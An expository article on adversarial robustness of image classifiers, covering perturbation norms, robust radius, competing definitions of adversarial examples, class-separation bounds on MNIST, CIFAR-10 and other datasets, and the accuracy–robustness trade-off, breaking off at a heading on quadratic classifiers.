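# Classifier robustness and the separability of classes in input space

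## Classifiers, perturbations and three kinds of distance

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "dog", or an email to "spam" or "not spam". Machine-learning classifiers learn the assignment from labelled examples, and developers usually judge them by the share of new examples they classify correctly. Robustness is a separate property, which a classifier has if small changes to an input do not change the class it assigns. Neural networks that classify images very well can have remarkably poor robustness. Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2014 with pairs of images that look the same to a person but that a network puts in different classes. In *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) report that perturbations about 100 times smaller than a typical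 image change the class assigned by two well-known image networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

The amount of change a classifier can withstand should depend on how different the classes are. If some images of cats are nearly identical to images of dogs, pixel for pixel, then no classifier can be both correct and stable around them. Stating this precisely takes care because there are several ways to measure the difference between classes and to define an attack.

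### Input space and the decision boundary

A greyscale image with d pixels is a list of d numbers, so it is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the input space. Images in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, so they are points in 784 dimensions. Almost all images in that space look like static, and those recognisable as digits fill a tiny part of it.

A classifier divides the whole input space into regions, one for each class. A neural network typically computes a score for every class, and its output h(x) at the input x is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores tie and the output switches. The boundary between two classes is flat for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, but it can bend for a neural network. In both cases, the boundary runs through regions that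 contain no real images, which matters because a perturbed image need not be plausible.

### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is a list of d numbers added to the input, and a norm is a rule for measuring its size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that most work uses one of two norms. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a four-pixel image gives a perturbation with l2 size √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 and l-infinity size 0.1. The same change to every pixel of an MNIST digit still has l-infinity size 0.1, but its l2 size is 2.8. A perturbation budget e, the largest perturbation that a test allows, is therefore meaningful only when the norm is specified.

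The robust radius of a classifier at x is the size of the smallest perturbation to x that changes the classifier's answer. It equals the distance from x to the decision boundary (by convention, landing exactly on the boundary counts as a change). The average robustness is the mean of this distance over the data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguish it from the margin of a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier. The margin is the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary.

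The robust radius of a linear classifier is given by a one-line formula, but finding it for a network is a hard search problem. The size of any successful perturbation that an attack algorithm finds is only an upper bound on the network's robust radius.

Accuracy depends on the correct label, while the robust radius and its average do not. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy at budget e is the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point within e of the input. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call this astuteness. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at e = 0 and cannot rise as e grows.

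### Worst-case and random perturbations

All these definitions concern the worst perturbation of a given size. Random noise of the same size does much less harm. The reason is easiest to see with a flat boundary, where only the component of the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary moves the input closer to it. In d dimensions, that component is typically about 1/√d of the length of a random perturbation, so random noise has to be longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order √d to have the same effect.

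Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2015 and measured it on telling an MNIST 4 from a 5, with the images scaled to unit length. For a linear SVM, the average robustness was 0.08. The random-noise radius, defined as the greatest length at which no more than 1% of random perturbations change the answer, averaged 0.97, about twelve times as much. This matches the ratio expected from the geometry. In many dimensions, the component of the noise toward the boundary is roughly normally distributed, with standard deviation equal to the noise's length divided by √d, and a normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. With d = 784, the expected ratio is therefore √784 / 2.33 = 12.0.

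Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) went on to show in *Robustness of classifiers* that the same square root holds for curved boundaries, as long as they curve gently enough. They also showed that the factor is √(d/m) in the intermediate cases, where an attacker can search for the worst perturbation only within a random subspace of m dimensions. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the robust radius, which may still be too small for a person to notice.

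A good score against random noise is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 229 trained models and measures their probability of staying correct under random perturbations separately from their robustness to attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which training on randomly perturbed inputs improved that probability but left worst-case robustness near zero. "Robustness" on its own normally refers to the worst case.

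### Three distances

Arguments about robustness and class separation use three different distances, which can be distinguished with a toy problem from the 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues. The problem has two classes of 2 × 2 pixel images, one with a vertical stripe and the other with a horizontal stripe. The vertical images are also slightly brighter. Their stripe pixels have the value 1.05 and their other pixels 0.05, compared with 0.95 and −0.05 in the horizontal images.

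The distance from a point to the decision boundary depends on the classifier. A linear rule that adds up the four pixels and checks whether the total exceeds 2 classifies these images perfectly, since the totals are 2.2 and 1.8. But changing every pixel by 0.05 reaches its boundary, an l2 distance of 0.1. A quadratic rule that depends on the direction of the stripe is also always right, and its boundary is about 0.71 away. Two classifiers with perfect clean accuracy on the same data can therefore differ about sevenfold in robust radius.

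The distance from a point to the nearest point of another class does not depend on the classifier. Here every vertical image is 1.43 from every horizontal one. If a classifier gets both images right, the robust radius cannot exceed this distance, because the classifier's answer must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The smallest such distance in the data is the class separation, 2r.

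Distances between whole class distributions depend on the task, that is, on which inputs occur in each class and how often. The average vertical image is a uniform grey of 0.55 and the average horizontal image is a uniform grey of 0.45. The difference between them is exactly the four-pixel perturbation used above to illustrate the norms, so the class averages are only 0.2 apart. Pairing off vertical images with horizontal ones and taking the mean distance within pairs gives 1.43. Either can reasonably be called "the distance between the classes", but the distance between the averages is the one that limits linear classifiers.

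The gap between the first two distances is just as clear on real digits. In the 4-against-5 task, the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72, nine times the linear SVM's average robustness of 0.08. The most robust of the five classifiers tested, an SVM with a more flexible boundary, had an average robustness of 0.32 and a test error of 0.5%, compared with 7% for the linear SVM. The 0.72 figure comes from a sample of 2,000 images and somewhat overestimates the true gap, because a larger sample could only bring each image's nearest neighbour closer.

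### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is, roughly, an input that someone has altered so that a classifier goes wrong. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that the field has no standard definition, and he prefers one that does not require the alteration to be small. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use that do bound the perturbation. Here x is the original input, x′ the perturbed one, h the classifier's answer and c the true label. The three definitions differ in what they compare h(x′) with.

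| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | A perfect classifier | A constant classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | fails wherever the true label changes within the budget | never fails |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | never fails | fails wherever an input of another class lies within the budget |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | fails wherever the true label changes within the budget | fails on every input of the other classes, whatever the budget |

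The robust radius belongs to the prediction-change definition and robust accuracy to the corrupted-instance one.

The three coincide when two conditions hold. If the classifier is right about x, then h(x) = c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If the true label is the same everywhere within the budget, then c(x′) = c(x), so corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, which is why researchers who experiment on images can often ignore the distinction.

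Elsewhere it can be large. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of random bits, with distance counted in flipped bits, where the true rule answers "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule uses four bits and the classifier has learned a rule that uses twenty, including those four. A random input has about ten of the twenty bits off, so it takes about ten flips to change the classifier's "no" to a "yes", and the classifier looks very robust when measured by prediction change. But an attacker can cause an error with about two flips, which make the true answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

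Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default, and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues also choose it in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gets a similar effect by excluding perturbations that change the true label. In practice, however, the error-region condition usually can't be checked because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, labels for the perturbed points are usually unavailable. The corrupted-instance condition requires only the original input's label, and prediction change requires no labels.

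### The constant classifier

A constant classifier, such as one that labels every input "cat", has no decision boundary, so its robust radius is infinite at every point. With ten equally common classes, however, its clean accuracy is only 10%. Any claim about robust radius therefore has to come with a statement of accuracy. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) deals with the problem by defining prediction-change robustness only for classifiers that are not constant.

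Robust accuracy, which requires the correct label, solves this problem only when the classes are far enough apart. Suppose the true label of a string of bits records whether the number of 1s is odd (its parity). Flipping any one bit changes the true label, so with a budget of one flip, a classifier that computes parity perfectly has a robust accuracy of zero, while a constant classifier scores one half. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses this example to show that the true labelling function need not be the best classifier by the corrupted-instance measure. It adds that in a bounded input space, the best classifier becomes constant once the budget covers the whole space.

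Parity is an extreme case because every input is one flip away from an input of the other class. If inputs of different classes were always more than two flips apart, the perfect classifier could be extended to the gap between the classes so that no single flip of an input from either class would change its answer. Gourdeau and colleagues express this requirement geometrically, as the condition that the two classes must not overlap when each is expanded outward by the perturbation budget. The usual measure of robustness therefore already assumes something about class separation, which raises the question of the exact sense in which robustness measures how separable the classes are.

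## The smallest distance between classes

Yang and colleagues define class separation using the support of each class, the set of all inputs that can occur in it. The distance between two supports is the smallest distance between a point in one and a point in the other. The data are r-separated if this distance is at least 2r for every pair of classes.

The factor of 2 gives each class a buffer of width r. The definition ignores how likely each input is, so a pair of nearly identical cat and dog images that turns up once in a billion draws lowers the class separation as much as a common pair would.

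### A ceiling on the robust radius

The distance between two correctly classified points of different classes limits the robust radius of each, and it also limits the sum of the two. Let x and x′ belong to different classes and lie a distance D apart, and suppose that a classifier labels both correctly. Then their robust radii add up to at most D:

ρ(x) + ρ(x′) ≤ D

To see why, suppose the sum were larger than D. The classifier gives every point inside the ball of radius ρ(x) around x the same label as x, and every point inside the ball of radius ρ(x′) around x′ the same label as x′. Because the radii add up to more than D, the balls would overlap, and some point on the straight line from x to x′ would lie inside both. The classifier would have to give that point the labels of both x and x′, which is impossible because the labels differ.

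The argument works in any norm, since a point 30% of the way along the line is 0.3D from x. But it requires the points on the line to be possible inputs. If inputs are strings of bits, nothing lies between two strings that differ in a single bit, and the inequality fails. For example, a classifier that computes parity has a robust radius of one flip at each string, so the radii add up to two, but the strings are only one flip apart.

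For the closest pair of points from different classes, the two robust radii add up to at most 2r, so at least one of them is no larger than r. Moving the boundary toward one point can increase the other point's radius, but it reduces the radius of the point it approaches. For the striped 2 × 2 images, the quadratic rule's robust radii of about 0.71 on either side add up to almost the whole distance of 1.43, so no correct classifier could do noticeably better on both classes. The linear rule uses only 0.2 of that distance.

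The ceiling applies only to classifiers that classify both points correctly, so it doesn't limit a constant classifier. A budget of r or more guarantees a failure at one of the two closest points, but in a dataset of 60,000 images one failure hardly matters. The total number of guaranteed failures depends on how many close pairs there are and how they share points. The optimal robust error, covered in a later section, measures this.

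### A classifier that reaches the ceiling

Yang and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the data are r-separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. Their classifier picks the class whose support is nearest. It scores class i at the point x by the distance from x to the support of class i, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score.

1. *The scores change slowly.* Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any fixed set by at most t. (By the triangle inequality, going back to the old position and from there to the set costs at most t extra.) Each score therefore changes by at most t/r, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.
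2. *The correct class leads by at least 2.* A point of class y lies in the support of y, so its score for y is 0. Its distance to every other support is at least 2r, so every other score is at least 2r/r = 2.
3. *A perturbation smaller than r cannot close the gap.* It raises the score for y to less than 1 and leaves every other score above 1. Class y still has the lowest score.

So every point that can occur has a robust radius of at least r, and robust accuracy is 1 at any budget below r. The published theorem also includes a budget of exactly r, but its inequalities allow a tie there. If the only cat is at 0 on a line and the only dog is at 2r, the point at r is at distance r from both, and no tie-breaking rule can give it both labels. The exception has no practical importance, but it shows that the theorem's radius equals the ceiling, since r is the largest robust radius that a correct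 classifier can guarantee for both points of the closest pair.

The last two steps do not depend on where the scores came from. If the correct class leads by m at some point and each score has a Lipschitz constant of L around that point, the lead can shrink by at most 2L per unit of perturbation, so the robust radius is at least m/(2L). Here m = 2 and L = 1/r, so this bound equals r. A trained network with large leads and small Lipschitz constants would get the same guarantee.

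For two classes, the classifier needs only one score, which is the distance to the negative support minus the distance to the positive support, all divided by 2r. The sign of the score gives the predicted class, and its absolute value is at least 1 at every point in either support. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two interleaved spirals, where the decision boundary runs between the arms at an equal distance from both.

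This is an existence proof, and the classifier in it cannot be built from data alone, because computing the scores requires the supports, meaning every input that could ever occur. Given only a finite sample, the closest available rule is one-nearest-neighbour, which copies the label of the closest training example. The two agree only in the limit of unlimited data. The proof also does not establish that a network of practical size can represent such a function or that training would find it, and a later section takes up both questions. Yang and colleagues addressed representation by training standard networks with access to the test images. The networks' accuracies under attack were 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Standard networks can evidently fit those images robustly, but this provides no evidence about new images, because the networks had already seen the test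 set.

### Distances in four image datasets

Whether the theorem applies to real tasks depends on how far apart real classes are. Yang and colleagues measured this in the l-infinity norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from the ImageNet collection, grouped into nine kinds of animal). For every training and test image, they used exact search to find the closest training image with a different label.

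| Dataset | Budget e | Twice the budget, 2e | Smallest train–train distance | Smallest test–train distance | Train–train distance divided by 2e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The theorem requires r to exceed e, so the smallest distance between classes must exceed 2e. It does in all four datasets. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with a smallest distance 1.5 times 2e.

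The caption of the original table gives the separation as 3 to 7 times the typical perturbation radius, e. That range comes from dividing the separation by e instead of 2e, and it fits only the first three datasets (7.4, 6.8 and 3.0). The ratio for Restricted ImageNet is 36. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) repeats the range but applies it to r. The measured distance is 2r, so on those three datasets r is only 1.5 to 3.7 times e.

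Whether the condition holds also depends on the budget e. Researchers often test MNIST classifiers at e = 0.3, where 2e is 0.6 and the condition holds. At e = 0.4 it fails, because 2e is 0.8 and the closest two training images from different classes are only 0.737 apart, so no classifier can be robustly correct on both.

The SVHN figure also depends on cleaning the data. One image appears twice in the SVHN training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, so the class separation of the raw data is exactly zero. Another pair is very close because one image is plainly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues reached 0.094 by removing three examples out of 73,257. They also removed three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels and two very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. This is reasonable, since labelling errors don't reflect the true distance between classes. But it shows that a minimum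 is a fragile summary of a dataset, because a single bad label can reduce it from a comfortable margin to zero while changing the best achievable robust accuracy by about one part in 73,000.

In an experiment in the same paper's appendix, Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random and measured the distances again. The smallest train–train distance fell to 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, both still above 2e. It fell below 2e on the other two datasets, to 0.012 on SVHN and to zero on Restricted ImageNet, which contains duplicate images. The theorem therefore implies that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier would exist for the CIFAR-10 training images even with random labels.

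They read the drop in the minimum as evidence that images of different classes are farther apart than images of the same class. The averages support this on MNIST, where the mean distance to the nearest differently labelled training image was 0.990 with the true labels and 0.902 with random ones. On CIFAR-10 the two means were nearly equal, at 0.479 and 0.476. With ten random labels, about nine images in ten have a closest neighbour with a different label, so 0.476 is close to the mean distance to the nearest image of any class. A typical CIFAR-10 image is thus hardly farther from the nearest image of another class than from the nearest image overall. Much of the separation in the table arises because any two photographs differ a good deal in at least one of their thousands of pixel values.

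### From a sample to a distribution

The theorem is about the distance between the supports of the classes, while the table reports distances between sampled points. Every pair in a sample is also a pair in the supports, so the smallest distance in the sample can overestimate the true one but never underestimate it. Adding points to the sample can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Consistent with this, the test–train minimum, which comes from fewer pairs, is larger than the train–train minimum on all four datasets.

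Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but argue that even if the supports come close together somewhere, images near those places must be rare, or some would have appeared in the test sets. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lay within 0.062 of a differently labelled training image. If the test images are a random sample, the proportion of all such images that do is probably below 0.03%, using the rule of thumb that an event not seen in n trials has a probability below 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound is useful, but it covers only closeness to the 50,000 training images, while the theorem requires images to be far from every image of another class that could ever occur. In 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 points leave nearly all of the support unsampled.

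Some later work assumes that the separation between classes in a sample holds across their full supports. To estimate how often a classifier will fail in use, Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into cells small enough that each should contain only one true class. They assume that the necessary cell size "can be sufficiently estimated from the existing dataset". In their worked example, a set of points in a unit square, the closest differently labelled points are 0.004013 apart, so they use cells 0.004 wide. Because the estimate is biased upward and the margin is only a third of one percent, one new pair of differently labelled points could easily be closer together than the cell width. To allow for this, they count any cell found to contain both classes as a certain failure. This precaution is sensible in two dimensions, where there are 62,500 cells and many contain data.

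### Small perturbations that change the class

A larger sample would not help if the dataset's source leaves out the images that matter. MNIST's labels are correct for its own images, but people can also read digits that no one would have put into MNIST. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such images close to real MNIST images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

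Their algorithm starts from a test digit and a training digit of another class. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes the training digit to match the test digit as well as possible, then moves the test digit toward it as far as the budget allows. They made 100 images this way at each budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

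| l-infinity budget | Class changed, by algorithm | Class changed, by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unmodified digits changed class. The relevant threshold for these budgets is half of MNIST's smallest distance between classes, 0.737 / 2 = 0.37. A budget of 0.3 is below this threshold, so by the existence theorem there is a classifier that gives every MNIST image's original label to all points within 0.3 of that image. For about a fifth of the images, the algorithm found a point within that distance where people see a different digit. The classifier would be perfect by the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example, but wrong at those points by the error-region definition.

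The same thing happened to a real classifier, whose defence was published in 2019 with a proof that for 87% of MNIST test images, no l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its answer from the correct label. On the 100 algorithmic examples at that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human labellers on 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade examples it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct, but the region over which it guaranteed the same answer includes images whose correct label is different.

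Tramèr and colleagues argue that training can produce such classifiers because MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Even an infinitely large MNIST might therefore not contain the altered images, and features that mean little for handwriting in general become reliable. For example, the number of bright pixels should be only weakly related to whether a digit is an 8, but within MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and it remains usable after changes of 0.4 to every pixel. Training on rotated and shifted digits made their models agree with people more often, though the models trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

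Switching to another norm would not remove the problem. A distance is aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

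If a change of 0.3 can turn one readable digit into another, the smallest distance between classes, taken over everything people can read as a digit, is at most 0.3 instead of 0.737. A distance of 0.3 is still more than twice the budget of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues use for MNIST, but the margin, which is half the distance divided by the budget, falls from 3.7 to at most 1.5. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which changes of 25/255, or 0.098, reliably misled human labellers. This is slightly less than 0.106, which is half the measured distance, and about three times the usual budget. People would probably still assign nearly all images to the same class after changes within the budgets that researchers normally test, but the dataset measurements exaggerate how much larger the changes could be without altering the class.

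Two later studies support this. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues concluded that the algorithm doesn't determine the new labels correctly and asked ten people to relabel 500 of its images. They then tested networks on the 100 handmade images from the original study. An ordinary network's labels matched people's on 80.0% of them. A network trained against l-infinity perturbations of 0.3 matched on only 57.9%, but its accuracy under attack was 88.9%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. A network trained on both kinds of altered image at once matched on 71.0% and had 79.0% accuracy under attack, which put it between the other two on both measures.

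In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used photographs instead of digits. They altered images from the nine Restricted ImageNet classes by up to 30 in the l2 norm, then showed each one to people for a fifth of a second. Random changes of that size do not disturb human judgement, and neither did changes designed to fool an ordinary network. But when the researchers used a network trained to be robust to find the changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

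A budget of 30 is large by the standards of robustness tests. These images have 150,528 pixel values, so changing each of them by 0.005, the l-infinity budget in the table above, gives an l2 size of only 1.9. The finding still shows that some changes that are small compared with the distance between typical photographs can alter people's judgements. Most work on defences excludes such changes by definition. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, for example, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) assume a single true boundary given by human judgement and exclude any perturbation that crosses it as "image counterfeiting".

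### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Training a network to be robust usually makes it less accurate on unperturbed images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to attack. On its fitted curve, the l-infinity distance of the attack falls from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. Stalder and colleagues later found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. Adding noise and a filter to a standard network raised its accuracy under an l-infinity attack of about 8/255 from 0.2% to 36.5% but lowered its clean accuracy from 74.5% to 67.9%.

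If class separation determines what is possible, a classifier should be able to avoid this loss of accuracy wherever the budget is below r. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that the loss may be unavoidable, and constructed a distribution on which it provably is. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, for example 3/√d.

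Each of the d weak features is nearly useless alone, but their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. With η = 3/√d, this mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An l-infinity perturbation of size 2η can shift every weak feature against the label, which moves the mean to −ηy and makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is safe from this attack, because flipping that feature's sign takes a perturbation of 1, but it is right only 95% of the time.

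The theorem also limits classifiers that combine the two sources. At a budget of 2η or more, a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ for p = 95%. This is because the attack makes ordinary inputs indistinguishable from unusual ones. Consider an input with label +1 whose first feature is correct. After the attack, its first feature still points to +1 but its weak features look like those of class −1, just as in an untouched input with label −1 and a misleading first feature. Inputs with a misleading first feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 1% of all inputs wrong, so it must classify at least four-fifths of these misleading inputs correctly. It then gets at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs wrong, because they look the same but have the opposite label. Its robust accuracy is therefore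 at most one-fifth of 95%, or 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. Tsipras and colleagues saw signs of this in trained networks, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. They also doubt that human vision proves a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, because networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

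Yang and colleagues reply that image data differ from the constructed distribution. In that distribution, inputs of the two classes can be arbitrarily close, because normal distributions have unlimited tails and the first feature is sometimes wrong. The distribution is therefore not r-separated for any positive r, whereas the four image datasets, once cleaned, are separated by more than 2e. The theorem also applies only when the budget is at least the distance between the class means, and the usual budgets for images are well below r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is "not intrinsic" and blame current training methods, whose shortcomings are discussed in a later section.

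This reply is right that accuracy and robustness cannot conflict at budgets below r if the supports of the image classes are r-separated. Its empirical part is much weaker, because a sample from the constructed distribution would pass the same test. Suppose we draw 60,000 examples with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Two examples with opposite labels differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and their l-infinity distance is at least the largest of these 10,000 differences. The chance that all the differences are below 4 is less than 1 in 10²⁰. The sample contains only about 900 million opposite pairs, so the smallest distance between its classes almost certainly exceeds 4. The existence theorem requires a separation of 0.12, which is twice the attack's budget of 0.06. The sample's separation is more than 30 times that, a wider margin than any of the four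 image datasets has, yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples from the same distribution.

A network with enough capacity could fit that sample robustly, just as networks trained on the test images could fit CIFAR-10, but it would gain nothing on fresh data. The smallest distance in a sample therefore cannot show which side is right about images. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a conflict is possible, but not that images resemble their construction. Whether the conflict exists for photographs of cats and dogs depends on how the two distributions overlap after perturbation.

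The reply's comparison of budgets has a related weakness, because it uses r for two different distances. In the constructed distribution, 2r is the distance between the class means, measured along the weak features. In the image datasets, 2r is the smallest distance between two examples. With the numbers above, the distance between the means is 0.06, the smallest distance in the sample is more than 4, and the smallest distance between the supports is zero. Of these, only the distance between the means determines how far an attacker must push the average of the weak features to defeat a classifier that relies on it.

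## Distance between class averages as a limit on simple classifiers

The distance between class means also matters outside the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved that it limits the average robustness of every accurate linear classifier on any two-class task. They call this distance a distinguishability measure, a number that depends only on the class distributions and bounds the robustness of every classifier in a family, however it was trained. Quadratic classifiers have a different measure and usually a higher limit. Fawzi and colleagues wrote in the preprint that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first theory of the instability that Szegedy and colleagues had found in deep networks.

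### From the score to the boundary

The framework has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose inputs all lie within a distance M of the origin. The classifier computes a score f(x) and answers with its sign. Average robustness, measured here in the l2 norm, ignores the true label, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong still adds a positive distance to the average. Szegedy and colleagues had averaged the size of the perturbation needed to cause a mistake, which is zero for such an input. Their average is never larger than average robustness, so any upper limit on average robustness also applies to theirs.

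An upper limit requires some guarantee that the boundary is close when the score is small. This is not automatic, because a function could output 0.001 at points very far from its boundary. Fawzi and colleagues therefore assume that there are constants τ > 0 and 0 < γ ≤ 1 such that, at every possible input,

distance from x to the boundary ≤ τ |f(x)|^γ

This puts a ceiling on the robust radius, whereas a Lipschitz constant puts a floor under it.

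The general bound follows in three steps.

1. *Average the distances.* The average robustness is at most τ times the mean of |f(x)|^γ. Because γ is at most 1, Jensen's inequality bounds this by τ times (the mean of |f(x)|)^γ.
2. *Bring in the labels.* Where the classifier is right, |f(x)| equals the label times the score. Where it is wrong, |f(x)| equals the label times the score plus 2|f(x)|. If F is the largest possible |f(x)| and δ is the clean error, the mean of |f(x)| is therefore at most the mean of label times score, plus 2Fδ.
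3. *Split by class.* The mean of label times score is p₊f̄₊ − p₋f̄₋, where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of the two classes and f̄₊ and f̄₋ are their average scores.

Together these give

average robustness ≤ τ (p₊f̄₊ − p₋f̄₋ + 2Fδ)^γ

The published bound has an extra factor of 4^(1−γ), which equals 1 for linear classifiers and 2 for quadratic ones. The factor appears because the proof splits the inputs into four groups, by class and by the classifier's answer, and applies Jensen's inequality to each group separately. Applying the inequality once to all the inputs removes the factor.

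The assumption is mild. Earlier mathematical work had established it for all analytic functions on a bounded region and, with γ = 1, for piecewise linear functions, which include many common neural networks. But nobody had worked out τ for such networks, so the bound cannot be calculated for them. Fawzi and colleagues list this as an open problem in the 2018 journal version.

### Linear classifiers

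For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest perturbation from x to the boundary runs along w, by a lemma in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026). Its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖, so the assumption holds with equality for γ = 1 and τ = 1/‖w‖.

The limit then has a simple geometric explanation. Suppose the classifier makes no errors. All the points of a class lie on one side of a flat boundary, so their average distance from it equals the distance of the class mean from it. The two class means lie on opposite sides, so their distances from the boundary add up to at most the distance between them, just as the robust radii of two correctly classified points do. If the classes are equally common, the average robustness is the mean of these two distances:

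average robustness ≤ ½ ‖m₊ − m₋‖

where m₊ and m₋ are the class means. The offset b plays no part, because shifting the boundary toward one mean takes it the same distance away from the other.

Equality holds when the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the means. The classifier that assigns every input to the class with the nearer mean has such a boundary, so it is the most robust linear classifier on average whenever it makes no errors. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) traces this kind of rule back to the last century and claims that changing only a network's decision rule can substantially change its adversarial robustness.

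If one class is more common than the other, the same argument limits the robustness of an error-free linear classifier to the larger class's share of the data times the distance between the means. The published theorem gives a looser limit when the means are close, because it includes a term M|p₊ − p₋|. With a 90:10 split, that term is 0.8M even if the means coincide.

The limit on average robustness rises with the classifier's error rate, δ. For equally common classes, the theorem adds 2Mδ if the boundary passes through the origin and 4Mδ if it need not. This added term can be larger than the term for the distance between the class means. In one experiment, Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear SVM to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 photographs scaled to unit length, so that M = 1. Half the distance between the class means was about 0.06, and the classifier's average robustness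 was 0.04. The classifier misclassified 14.5% of the training images, so the theorem's limit was 0.06 + 2 × 0.145 = 0.35, or 0.64 with an offset.

Fawzi and colleagues infer from the small distance between the means that the limit is lower for these photographs than for their handwritten digits, but it is higher when the error terms are included. The distance between the means may still explain the SVM's fragility. Each misclassified point adds only twice its distance from the boundary, and such points often lie close to it. The theorem's limit has to cover the case where they lie as far away as the data allow.

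### Quadratic classifiers

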